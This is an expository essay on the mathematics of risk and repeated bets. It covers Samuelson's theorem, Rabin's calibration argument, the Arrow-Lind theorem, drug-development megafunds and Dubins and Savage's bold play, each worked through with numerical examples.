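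For example, +1 could stand for a patient with a mild illness and −1 for one without it, and the noisy reading could come from a blood test. Suppose that missing the illness is as bad as diagnosing it in a healthy patient. A doctor with no idea how common the illness is could follow Wald's approach, which for losses is called *minimax*, and choose the method with the lowest worst-case error rate. She would then diagnose the illness whenever the reading is above 0. She is wrong only when the noise moves the reading by more than 1 toward the wrong diagnosis, which happens with probability 15.9% for ill and healthy patients alike. Moving the cutoff either way would raise the error rate for one of the groups.

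Under minimax she uses the same cutoff for a million patients as for one. To see why, imagine that a fair coin had decided whether each patient was ill. The other patients' readings would then be no help in diagnosing any given patient, and every method would be wrong at least 15.9% of the time on average. Its worst case is therefore at least that bad, however many patients there are.

But if only 10% of patients are ill, she can do much better. A reading of x is e²ˣ times as likely from an ill patient as from a healthy one. If a share p of patients are ill, a patient with that reading is more likely to be ill than healthy only when p × e²ˣ > 1 − p, or x > ½ ln((1 − p)/p). For p = 10%, the cutoff is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. With this cutoff, the doctor misses 54% of ill patients but wrongly diagnoses only 1.8% of healthy ones, so her overall error rate is 0.1 × 54% + 0.9 × 1.8%, or about 7%.

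She can estimate p from the test readings, so she does not need to know it in advance. The noise averages out over many patients, so the mean reading will be close to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the mean reading is −0.8, she estimates p as (−0.8 + 1)/2, or 10%. With a hundred patients, the standard deviation of this estimate is 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough. If she estimated 5% or 15% when the true figure is 10%, her cutoff would still give an error rate of only 7.4% or 7.3%.

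Robbins's method does slightly worse than minimax when the minimax doctor's pessimism is justified. If exactly half of the hundred patients are ill, the best cutoff is 0, and errors in estimating that share raise the error rate of Robbins's method by about a tenth of a percentage point. When only 10% are ill, however, its error rate is almost 9 points lower than minimax's. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* extends Robbins's approach to other pairs of known distributions. The example is also an early case of *empirical Bayes* methods, which estimate the background probabilities from the data. Gu and Koenker (2016), in *On a Problem of Robbins*, use it to illustrate how those methods have developed.

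A doctor with a single patient gains nothing from this. She could estimate the share of ill patients from her one reading, but the standard deviation of the estimate would be 50 percentage points. If she put that estimate into the formula, she would diagnose the illness exactly when the reading was above 0, which is the minimax rule again. To do better, she would need information about how common the illness is, which she may be able to get from other doctors' test records for similar patients without treating many patients herself.

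The adjusted cutoff reduces wrong diagnoses on average across many patients, but it raises the risk for ill patients from 15.9% to 54%. A patient who thinks her chance of being ill is 10%, like everyone else's, should still prefer it, because it lowers her own risk of a wrong diagnosis to 7%. A patient who already suspects that she is ill might reasonably ask for the minimax cutoff instead.

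## Adding bets, dividing bets, and how many are enough

Samuelson thought that insurers reduce each person's risk mainly by dividing risks among more people, and much less by adding new risks. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it could lose. If it is instead split among more owners while insuring the same ships, each owner has less at stake. He thought that people confuse these two things when they give insurance as an example of safety in numbers.

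Suppose a company insures ships for a year at a premium of $60,000 each. Every ship has an independent 5% chance of sinking, which would cost the company $1 million. The table shows what each of the company's owners faces.

| Ships | Owners | Expected profit per owner | Standard deviation per owner | Worst result per owner | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $1 million | $2.2 million | −$94 million | 23% |
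| 200 | 1 | $2 million | $3.1 million | −$188 million | 20% |
| 200 | 2 | $1 million | $1.5 million | −$94 million | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | −$47 million | 23% |

Bringing in a second owner halves each owner's gains and losses but doesn't change the chance of a loss. Adding ships does lower that chance, but doubling their number lowers it by only 3 percentage points. If the company doubles both ships and owners, each owner has the same expected profit and worst result as the original sole owner, but a smaller spread of results. Samuelson regarded this case as the germ of truth in the saying.

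He thought his colleague had really wanted to divide his risk, and should have asked for a hundred coin bets, each risking $1 to win $2. These have an expected total of $50 and a worst case of −$100, the same as one bet at full stakes. But the standard deviation falls from $150 to $15, and the chance of an overall loss from 50% to about 1 in 2,300. However, the colleague gives up the $5,000 he could expect to win from a hundred bets at full stakes.

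The difference is clear for an agent who values a bet at its mean minus a penalty for its variance, μ − ασ², where α measures how much she dislikes variance. In *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff Given Repeated Gambles*, Chen, Epstein and Zhang study such an agent when she repeatedly chooses among bets she cannot divide. Repeating a bet n times multiplies both the mean and the variance by n, so she values the series at n(μ − ασ²), and if she dislikes one bet, she dislikes any number of them. With α = 0.01, she values one coin bet at 50 − 225 = −$175 and a hundred at −$17,500. If she could shrink each of the n bets to 1/n of its size, she would value the series at μ − ασ²/n, which is $47.75 for a hundred coin bets.

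### Why a small enough stake is acceptable

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once told Samuelson that a coward is someone who won't bet even when offered two-to-one odds and his choice of side. Samuelson replied that Ulam should have specified a *sufficiently small* bet, since anyone might reasonably refuse a large one.

Samuelson's correction follows from a Taylor expansion. Suppose an agent has wealth w and a smooth utility function u, and can take any fraction s of a bet X. For small s, her utility afterwards is approximately

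u(w + sX) ≈ u(w) + s·u′(w)·X + ½s²·u″(w)·X².

Averaging over the possible results, the bet changes her expected utility by about

s·u′(w)·μ + ½s²·u″(w)·E[X²],

where E[X²] is the average of the squared result. The first term is positive for a favourable bet. The second is negative for a risk-averse agent, whose utility curve bends downwards. Halving the stake halves the first term but quarters the second, so the first term wins once the stake is small enough. She accepts when s is below about 2μ/(A·E[X²]), where A = −u″(w)/u′(w) is her *absolute risk aversion*.

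The agent with square-root utility and $100 refused the coin bet. For her, A is 1/200 and E[X²] is ½ × 200² + ½ × 100² = 25,000, so by the formula she will accept any fraction of the bet up to 80%. The exact limit is 8/9, or risking $88.89 to win $177.78. A hundred bets, each risking $1 to win $2, give her an expected utility of about 12.2, compared with 10 for refusing and 8.7 for the single full bet.

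The argument needs a smooth utility function. Samuelson admits in a footnote that it doesn't apply to someone whose utility function has a corner at his present wealth. If every dollar lost counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained, the coin bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, and a bet one hundredth the size is worth −0.25, so he refuses at any stake. Samuelson answers that Ulam could give the man a dollar, which would move him off the corner, and then see whether he accepts a small bet. This works only if the corner stays where it was, and it would move if the man soon came to think of the extra dollar as his own.

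An agent who follows Buchak's theory can also refuse a favourable bet at every size. With r(p) = p² and every dollar counting the same, she valued the coin bet at −$25, so she values the $1 version at −25 cents. But she values a hundred of the $1 bets together at about $42, because their total varies little around $50. She therefore accepts the small bets only if she considers them as a package.

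### Dividing one risk among many people

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied the idea of dividing risk to public projects. They proved that, under certain conditions, the total cost of a project's risk falls towards zero as more people share it, so a government can judge the project by its expected net benefit alone. The result holds because the government distributes each risk among many people, "not because the government is able to pool investments", as Gardner (1979) quotes them in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*. It can therefore justify risk neutrality about a project that the government undertakes only once.

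Suppose a project has an expected benefit of $1 million with a standard deviation of $50 million. Each taxpayer owns $50,000 and has logarithmic utility, so her absolute risk aversion, A, is 1/50,000. By the Taylor expansion, bearing an independent risk with standard deviation d costs her about ½Ad². If 10,000 taxpayers share the project equally, each expects to gain $100 but bears a risk with a standard deviation of $5,000, which costs her about $250, so the project is bad for her. If a million taxpayers share it equally, each expects to gain $1 and the risk costs her only about 2.5 cents.

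Dividing a bet among more people reduces each person's share of the reward as well as the risk. Sharpe and Tani describe the same two effects in an insurance syndicate whose payoffs are uncorrelated with its members' incomes. As the number of members, n, grows, each member's expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while her cost of bearing the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The total expected reward therefore stays the same while the total cost of risk falls in proportion to 1/n, so the syndicate approaches risk neutrality.

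Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the main conditions:

- The government takes all the benefits, pays all the costs, and passes the net result on through taxes.
- The project's return is independent of the income each person would have without it.
- Each person's share of the return shrinks to zero as the population grows.

Their short proof shows why the second condition matters. A tiny share of the return changes a person's utility by roughly the share multiplied by her marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar. If the return is independent of her income, the average of this product equals her average share multiplied by her average marginal utility. Marginal utility is always positive, so she gains exactly when the expected return is positive.

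If the project tends to fail when people are already poor, its losses come when a dollar matters most. Suppose each taxpayer's other wealth has a standard deviation of $5,000 and a correlation of 0.2 with the project's return. In the example with a million taxpayers, this correlation adds about $1 to each person's cost of risk, which cancels her expected gain. With a hundred million taxpayers, the expected gain and the added cost both fall to a cent, so dividing the project among more people doesn't help.

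Foldes and Rees think this condition is unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with national income. Taxes can also create dependence, because a project that changes tax revenue may change tax rates on people's other income. The condition about shares also fails for an electricity grid that must grow with the population, a project that serves a small group, and a public good such as clean air, which everyone enjoys in full. They conclude that the theorem applies in extremely restricted circumstances. Baumstark and Gollier nevertheless say it has played a crucial role in how governments around the world have evaluated policies since 1970. The example suggests that a government relying on the theorem should first check how a project's return moves with the economy.

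### How many bets make a gain probable

An agent who cannot share her risk may want to know how many independent bets will probably leave her ahead. The total from n bets has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so zero lies √n·μ/σ standard deviations below the mean. If the total roughly follows the bell curve, the agent reaches a given level of confidence when this distance equals the matching value z, which is 1.645 for 95%. Solving for n gives

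n ≈ (zσ/μ)².

For the thin-edge bet, μ is the edge over the certain unit, 1.01 − 1 = 0.01, and being ahead means having more than someone who took the certain unit every time.

| Bet | Edge μ | Standard deviation σ | Bets for 84% confidence | Bets for 95% | Bets for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin bet | $50 | $150 | 9 | 24 | 49 |
| Long shot | 1 | 8.7 | 76 | 206 | 411 |
| Thin-edge bet | 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.0 million | 2.7 million | 5.5 million |

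The size of the stake doesn't affect these numbers. If the stake is one hundredth as large, both the edge and the standard deviation are too, so the ratio σ/μ stays the same. But halving the edge without changing the standard deviation quadruples the number of bets needed. The thin-edge bet needs so many because its edge is a hundred times smaller than the long shot's, while its standard deviation is only slightly larger.

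The formula is quite accurate for 95% confidence. Exact calculation shows that the chance of an overall loss stays below 5% once there are at least 26 coin bets or 208 long shots. The formula is much less reliable for a small number of lopsided bets. The bell curve gives a 23% chance of being behind after either 40 or 41 long shots, but the exact chance jumps from 13% after 40 to 39% after 41.

The thin-edge bet's results stay lopsided for much longer. After 10,000 bets, an agent needs 100 wins to beat the certain option, which is the expected number. She trails about 49% of the time, whereas a bell-curve approximation gives 46%. Her chance of being ahead is lower than the 63% she had after 100 bets, and it climbs only slowly from there. Someone who accepts the thin-edge bet because she will probably end up ahead must be able to repeat it millions of times.

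### Bets that fail together

These numbers assume that the bets are independent. Suppose instead that every pair of bets has correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always win or lose together. The variance of the total then includes n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² in addition to the n variances of σ², so it equals nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r). The average result varies as much as the average of

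n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent bets. This *effective number* of bets can never exceed 1/r, however large n becomes.

| Correlation | Effective number of 10 bets | Of 100 bets | Of 1,000 bets | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand coin bets vary about as much as 20 independent ones, and by the formula, adding more bets never raises this effective number to the 24 needed for 95% confidence. To reach that confidence, the long shot needs a correlation below about 0.005, and the thin-edge bet needs one below about 1 in 2.7 million. The effective number describes only the spread of the results, so two sets of bets with the same correlation can have quite different chances of a loss.

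A mistake about the odds has the same effect as correlation, even if the outcome of one bet doesn't affect another. Suppose the agent thinks her chance of winning each coin toss is 50%, but the true chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70% for every toss. If she loses one toss, the true chance is more likely to be 30%, so she is more likely to lose the next. In general, if the true chance varies around its average p with standard deviation τ, the correlation between two bets is τ²/(p(1 − p)). Here it is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, so her effective number of bets can never exceed about 6.

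Her chance of an overall loss is 50% for one toss and falls to 29% for two. But if she keeps tossing long enough, she will almost certainly lose money with the 30% coin, which costs her $10 a toss on average. Her chance of a loss therefore rises back toward 50%, although her expected gain is still $50 a toss. She can avoid most of the losses by watching the results and stopping, if the terms of the bet allow it.

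The thin-edge bet is very sensitive to this kind of mistake. It beats the certain unit only if the chance of winning is above 1 in 101, or 0.990%. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.9% or 1.1%, the effective number of bets is at most 9,900, far short of 2.7 million. Repetition could assure the agent of a gain only if she knew the chance of winning to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

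### A fund of risky drugs

Drug development consists of expensive bets that usually fail. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, proposed a "megafund" that would finance many drug programmes at once. Their hypothetical programme costs $200 million over ten years and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $12.3 billion in year ten. The expected return is an attractive 11.9% a year, but an investor in one programme has a 95% chance of losing everything. They compared this with investing in 150 independent programmes. The last row of the table follows from their assumptions.

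| | One programme | 150 independent programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | $200 million | $30 billion |
| Expected annual return | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Standard deviation of annual return | 423% | 34.6% |
| Chance of no success | 95% | 0.05% |
| Chance of getting back less than the capital | 95% | 1.8% |

The megafund both adds programmes, which makes the proportion of successes more predictable, and divides the $30 billion among many investors, so that none has to risk the whole amount. It can also borrow. A company with a single programme would default on its bonds 95% of the time, but the fund could promise bondholders $24.6 billion in year ten and would default only if fewer than two programmes succeeded, a 0.4% chance.

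The fund is almost certain to produce at least one successful drug, but one brings in $12.3 billion, and the fund needs three to recover its $30 billion. To return 10% a year, it needs seven, and on the same assumptions it has a 37% chance of producing fewer.

Fernandez and colleagues point out that the example also depends on independence. If the programmes' returns had a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent programmes would be about 4.9 instead of 150, and the standard deviation of the annual return would be about 192% instead of 34.6%. Their main results use a more realistic simulation, based on the records of 733 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2011, with a correlation of 0.2 between the market values of any two drugs. In this simulation, a $5 billion fund with 100 drugs about to enter human trials and 100 in the first phase repaid its safest bonds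 in full 99.9% of the time. Its shareholders earned 8.9% a year on average, but lost money in 20% of the simulations.

A correlation between market values doesn't make the drugs themselves fail together. Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, object that earlier studies treated each drug's progress through its trials as independent, although two drugs that work in similar ways are likely to have similar results. They simulated a smaller fund of 23 drugs for rare diseases and varied the correlation between the trial results:

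| Correlation between trial results | Shareholders' expected annual return | Chance that shareholders lose money | Chance of default on the riskier bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 0.20% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 19.3% | 0.54% |
| 0.4 | 10.3% | 24.4% | 0.87% |

The expected return falls only slightly, but the chance of a loss more than doubles. The safest bonds hardly ever defaulted at any of these correlations, so correlation weakens the case for owning the fund more than the case for lending to it. Lo and Siah found no historical estimate of the correlation between drug projects. They chose 0.2 as a cautious guess, because many rare diseases come from single genes that act in unrelated ways.

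Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, drew real drugs at random and used their recorded outcomes. The chance of getting no approvals fell from 79% with one drug to less than 1% with 20, and the average number of approvals per billion dollars rose from 0.57 to 1.05. The rise in approvals per billion dollars probably comes from averaging a ratio, since drawing more drugs at random changes neither the expected approvals nor the expected cost per drug. For example, suppose one drug costs $2 billion and succeeds while another costs $0.5 billion and fails. Their separate ratios are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, but together they produce one approval for $2.5 billion, a ratio of 0.4.

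Their evidence on correlation is more informative. Drugs that act on the same biological target tend to succeed or fail together, and the database held an average of 13.7 drugs per target. Conter and Ion filled portfolios one target at a time, taking every drug aimed at each target. In every year they studied, this approach gave a lower average return relative to its standard deviation than a random portfolio of the same size. An investor who holds 20 drugs for one target may have little more protection than an investor who holds a few unrelated ones.

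*The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a $12.5 billion fund spread over eight areas of medicine and every stage of development. It predicts an average of 25 approved drugs and a return of 12% a year for shareholders. The paper also describes a much smaller real fund, the Global Health Investment Fund, which started in 2013 with $108 million and invests in about a dozen companies with products in late development.

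Some drug companies work on a similar principle. *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* (Kumar, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents BridgeBio, which develops drugs for rare and genetic diseases, as a working example of a portfolio with low correlations. Kumar founded the company, so the assessment is not independent. The biotechnology blog Owl Posting reports that BridgeBio's shares fell 72% in one day in late 2021, when its leading drug failed the first test of a late-stage trial, although the company had four other drugs in trials. The drug later succeeded on a longer-term measure and won approval.

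Owl Posting takes the fall as a sign that investors had stopped believing in the portfolio. But it could also mean that the company was never very diversified. For independent bets of unequal size, the effective number of bets is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. If one drug made up 72% of BridgeBio's value and the other four 7% each, the effective number was about 1.9.

A second company, Centessa, brought together ten businesses working on largely unrelated diseases and went public in 2021. Owl Posting reports that within eighteen months Centessa was closing some of the businesses, after several drugs failed and funding became scarce. It then concentrated on sleep disorders, and the drug company Lilly bought it for $6.3 billion in 2026. Centessa's failure as a portfolio shows a practical problem with adding bets. If later stages need new money, a market crash can cut off funding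 for every bet at once, even when the diseases are unrelated. According to Owl Posting, nobody has yet issued bonds backed by drugs still in trials, so the part of the megafund that did best in the simulations remains untried.

### When the odds are unfavourable

If the edge is negative, more bets make a loss more likely. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied how a gambler can best reach a target when the odds are against her. Suppose she has $20, needs $40 tonight, and can only bet on red at American roulette. Red wins on 18 of the 38 numbers and pays even money, so she has a 47.4% chance of winning each spin and loses an average of 5.3 cents for every dollar staked.

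If she stakes the whole $20 at once, she has a 47.4% chance of doubling it. Suppose instead that she bets $1 at a time until she has either $40 or nothing. Let h(k) be her chance of success when she has k dollars. She moves to k + 1 with probability p and to k − 1 with probability q = 1 − p, so h(k) = p·h(k + 1) + q·h(k − 1). Rearranging this shows that each extra dollar adds q/p times as much to her chance as the dollar before. Since h(0) = 0 and h(40) = 1, her chance of success starting from $20 is

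h(20) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)²⁰).

For this wheel q/p is 10/9, and the result is only 10.8%.

| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching $40 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 47.4% | $20 |
| $10 | 44.8% | $40 |
| $5 | 39.6% | $79 |
| $2 | 25.9% | $184 |
| $1 | 10.8% | $298 |

The last column shows the reason for the fall. With small stakes she needs many spins to reach $0 or $40, so she stakes the same dollars repeatedly. She loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar staked, whatever the size of the bet, so her expected loss is about $1 with a single $20 bet and almost $16 with $1 bets. If she divided her $20 into twenty $1 bets and then stopped, her expected loss would still be about $1, but she would reach $40 only if she won all twenty, a chance of about one in 3 million.

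Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives her a better chance than *bold play*, in which she always stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With $30, for example, she should stake $10 and, if she loses, her remaining $20. This succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 34% for $1 bets. Bold play suits a gambler who cares only about reaching $40, and if she can do without the money she should not play at all.

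The casino would prefer her to bet $1 at a time until she reaches her target or has nothing left, because it then takes her $20 in 89% of cases, compared with 53% if she stakes it all at once.

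## Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred: Samuelson's theorem

Repeating a roulette bet cannot make it profitable, because the player expects to lose money on every spin. Samuelson applied the same reasoning to utility. He proved that if an agent maximises expected utility, and would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she could reach during a series of such bets, she must refuse the whole series. Even if the bet is favourable, each repetition would lower her expected utility.

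For a hundred coin bets, this range runs from $9,900 below her present wealth to $19,800 above it, the lowest and highest points she can reach with one toss still to come. Samuelson's colleague had told him that he wanted to maximise expected utility. If the colleague would still have refused a single toss after gaining or losing such sums, his two answers were inconsistent.

### Working backwards from the last toss

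Samuelson's informal explanation starts with the first toss. Accepting two tosses means accepting one, which the agent thinks unwise, and then deciding about the other. Buchak, whom Stefánsson quotes, objects that this ignores what the agent can foresee. A bet that is not worth taking alone may be worth taking if it leads to further choices, so the agent cannot judge the first toss without knowing what she will be offered afterwards.

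Nothing follows the last toss, so a proof that begins there avoids the objection. Let w be the agent's wealth, S₉₉ her total winnings after 99 tosses and X₁₀₀ the result of the last toss. Whatever value s the first 99 tosses have produced, she would do better to stop:

E[u(w + s + X₁₀₀)] < u(w + s).

The tosses are independent, so the odds on the last one are the same for every s. Averaging both sides over the possible values of s gives

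E[u(w + S₁₀₀)] < E[u(w + S₉₉)].

She therefore prefers 99 tosses to a hundred. The same argument shows that she prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The theorem does not cover an agent who would accept the coin bet at some levels of wealth in the range, as Samuelson warns in a footnote. A long series might be her best choice if she would accept single tosses once she was richer, and if losses would not be infinitely bad for her when she was poorer.

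### The assumption that critics reject

An agent who maximises expected utility has to accept the averaging step. Stefánsson asks what the argument requires of someone who has not accepted that theory, and rebuilds it from three assumptions:

- Refusal: the agent prefers every level of wealth in the range to that same wealth plus a coin bet.
- Dominance: if she would rather not add another bet, whatever the result of the bets she already has, she prefers her present package to the larger one.
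- Transitivity: her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of that name.

Dominance compares the two packages given each possible result of the first 99 tosses, while the last toss is still uncertain. Stefánsson calls this kind of principle *event-wise dominance*. A weaker principle, *state-wise dominance*, compares options only in fully specified outcomes, which include the result of the last toss. State-wise dominance is much less controversial, but it does not support Samuelson's argument, because the larger package turns out better whenever the last toss wins.

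Stefánsson argues against event-wise dominance with a choice between two lotteries. One ticket out of 100 determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If a risk-averse agent knew the ticket was one of the first 34, she might prefer B, which would then guarantee her $2,400. If she knew it was one of the others, she would be indifferent, because both lotteries would pay nothing. Event-wise dominance therefore requires her to prefer B. But before she knows which ticket it is, she is choosing between a 33% chance of $3,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. Neither lottery guarantees her anything, so she may reasonably prefer A for its larger prize.

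Anyone who finds this pattern reasonable should reject event-wise dominance, so Stefánsson concludes that Samuelson's argument begs the question against them. He also asks why the relevant events should be the results of the first 99 tosses. If the agent divides these events further by the result of the last toss, the smaller package is no longer better in every case.

This defence has drawbacks. Someone who accepts a hundred tosses on these grounds knows that after 99 of them she will want to cancel the last one, however the others have turned out. Stefánsson acknowledges that she also needs a reason to judge a single coin bet alone rather than together with all the other bets in her life. Samuelson's colleague could not use this defence, because he said he accepted expected utility theory.

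### How extreme the refusal must be

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that absurd consequences follow from the modest-sounding assumption that an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the coin bet throughout the range. Suppose that losing $100 would lower the agent's utility by D. She refuses the coin bet at her present wealth, so gaining $200 adds at most D. Her utility curve flattens as she gets richer, so the second $100 of that gain adds at most ½D.

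She would also refuse the coin bet if she were $200 richer, so the next $200 would add no more utility than the $100 just below it, which adds at most ½D. The $200 after that would add at most ¼D, and so on. Together these gains add less than 2D, however large the prize.

Losing $200 would lower her utility by more than that. Losing the first $100 lowers it by D. If she were already $100 poorer, she would still refuse the coin bet, so losing another $100 must lower her utility by at least as much as winning $200 would then raise it. That win would restore the D she had lost and add more. An agent who refuses the coin bet at every level of wealth must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning any sum at all.

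Rabin shows that an agent who refuses Samuelson's bet over exactly the range of wealth he assumed must also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000, which has an expected value of $9,900. Refusing a bet over a narrower range also has strange results. Suppose an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $100,000. If she has $90,000, she must refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

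Samuelson's proof is still valid, but hardly anyone can satisfy its premise. Rabin concludes that the diminishing value of money does not explain why people refuse bets of this size. He thinks loss aversion, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, explains it better.

### Agents for whom the number of bets never matters

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can satisfy the premise exactly. Her utility function is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a is her absolute risk aversion. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Her expected utility from n independent bets is therefore

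E[−e^(−a(w + Sₙ))] = −e^(−aw) × mⁿ, where m = E[e^(−aX)].

Refusing gives her −e^(−aw), so she accepts when mⁿ is less than 1. This happens exactly when m is less than 1, whatever n and w are. For the coin bet,

m = ½e^(−200a) + ½e^(100a),

which is below 1 only if a is below about 0.00481 per dollar. An agent with a = 0.004 finds one coin bet as good as a gift of $7.47, and a hundred as good as a gift of $747. An agent with a = 0.005 would pay up to $1.65 to avoid one coin bet and up to $165 to avoid a hundred.

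The second agent's refusal depends on results that almost never happen. If her utility is −1 when she refuses, a hundred coin bets give her an expected utility of about −2.3. Losing 82 or more tosses has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, yet these results alone contribute about −1.2, which is already below the −1 she gets by refusing. Even an agent with a = 0.00481, who is just indifferent to the coin bet, values an extra dollar about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much when she is $10,000 poorer. Rabin gives the same figure for the utility function that Samuelson's colleague would need.

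For any bet with a possible loss, m grows without limit as a increases, because the term for the loss eventually outweighs all the others. An exponential agent with a large enough a will therefore refuse the bet, however many repetitions she is offered. So no finite number of repetitions can make such a bet acceptable to every risk-averse agent.

Repetition can produce agreement in other comparisons. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) compares experiments that provide evidence about which of two hypotheses is true. In one example, one test gives a yes-or-no answer and the other gives a number between 0 and 1. If the hypotheses are initially equally likely, a single yes-or-no answer lets an agent guess correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 56.25% for a single number. But with enough independent results from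 each test, the numerical test is more useful for every decision that depends on which hypothesis is true.

They proved that, borderline cases aside, one experiment becomes better for everyone in this way exactly when it scores higher on every measure in a family called *Rényi divergences*. Repeating an experiment n times multiplies each of these measures by n, just as taking n bets multiplies ln m by n for the exponential agent, so repetition never changes how they rank two experiments. Their theorem is about evidence, although its proof compares sums of independent random variables. Exponential agents disagree about whether to take a single coin bet, and they still disagree however many bets are offered.

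### Agents who come round

Other expected-utility maximisers refuse one bet and accept many. Suppose an agent's utility function has a kink at her current wealth, so that each dollar below it counts 3.5 times as much as a dollar above it. One coin bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75 to her, and two are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 700 = −25. She therefore refuses one or two bets, but she accepts three or more.

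These answers match those of Samuelson's colleague, who refused one and two tosses but wanted a hundred. They do not contradict Samuelson's theorem, because the agent refuses single coin bets only when her wealth is within $60 of the corner. It would be an odd coincidence if the colleague's wealth had been in that narrow range when Samuelson made his offer.

Nielsen (1985) and Lippman and Mamer (1988) studied when an agent who refuses a single bet will accept enough repetitions of it. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, compared any two bets with different expected values. He showed that an agent will prefer enough repetitions of the bet with the higher expected value if her absolute risk aversion approaches zero both as her wealth rises without limit and as it falls without limit. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concluded that accepting a series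 of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual".

This work's central condition is that utility must not fall exponentially as wealth falls. As n grows, the chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially, while the largest possible loss grows only in proportion to n. If utility falls more slowly than any exponential function, the chance of a loss eventually shrinks faster than the harm from it grows. The agent with a corner meets this condition because her utility falls in a straight line.

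An agent who fails the condition may still accept a particular bet if it is repeated enough times. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles that Follows a Large Deviation* (Hammarlid, 2002) gives a test for this. Suppose the agent's present utility is zero and a loss of x dollars lowers it by at most Ce^(γx), for some constants C and γ. The losing results of n bets then reduce her expected utility by at most C × E[e^(−γSₙ)], which equals Cmⁿ with a = γ.

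If an exponential agent with risk aversion γ would accept the bet, m is below 1 and this amount shrinks to zero. Meanwhile, the chance of winning at least some fixed amount approaches 100%, so the winning results keep adding utility and she eventually accepts. For the coin bet, γ can be anything below 0.00481. Hammarlid also calculates a number of bets that is enough for her to accept. This number grows without limit as γ approaches the highest value the bet allows.

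The test also works for some bets that are not independent. In one of Hammarlid's examples, each round wins $2 or loses $1, but a win makes another win more likely. After a loss, the next round loses 12.5 cents on average, although the long-run average is a gain of about 10.5 cents a round. An agent still accepts a long enough series if her utility falls slowly enough, which here means that γ must be below 0.0685 per dollar. For independent rounds with the same prizes and an even chance of each, the limit is 0.481.

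### Decreasing risk aversion and the danger of ruin

Economists usually assume decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that agents become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, argues that such agents need more wealth to accept several bets than to accept one. His calculations use *constant relative risk aversion*, under which an agent's willingness to stake a given share of her wealth does not depend on how wealthy she is. When the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, an agent with wealth W has utility −1/W and absolute risk aversion 2/W.

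She is indifferent to a single coin bet when she has $400, so Whelan reports $401 as the lowest whole-dollar amount at which she accepts it. He considers only series of bets that leave her with at least $1 in the worst case.

| Number of coin bets | Wealth needed to keep $1 in the worst case | Wealth needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101 | $401 |
| 2 | $201 | $435 |
| 3 | $301 | $475 |
| 5 | $501 | $580 |
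| 8 | $801 | $815 |
| 11 | $1,101 | $1,103 |
| 13 | $1,301 | $1,301 |

Someone with $420 accepts one coin bet but refuses two. Everyone who can cover the worst case accepts thirteen bets, but they all have far more than the $401 at which they would accept one. In Whelan's calculations, nobody who refuses one bet accepts a larger number. Whelan also proves this for bets small enough that a second-order Taylor expansion describes their effect on utility. The expected gain from N bets is N times as large as from one, but the average squared result, which measures how much the risk lowers expected utility, is more than N times as large.

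Unlike the agents who accept the bets once there are enough of them, Whelan's agent can be ruined. Her utility falls to minus infinity as her wealth approaches zero, whereas the results of Hellwig and Ross apply to agents whose wealth can fall without limit and whose utility is finite at every level. If she has $390, she refuses one, two or three coin bets. Four could cost her $400, so she can never take the large number of bets that other agents would accept.

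Even without ruin, an agent with decreasing absolute risk aversion who refuses one coin bet must also refuse any sufficiently large number of them. If she refuses one, her absolute risk aversion must be above 0.00481 at some level of wealth the bet could bring her to. It is higher still at every lower level, so her utility falls too steeply as she loses wealth for her to pass Hammarlid's test.

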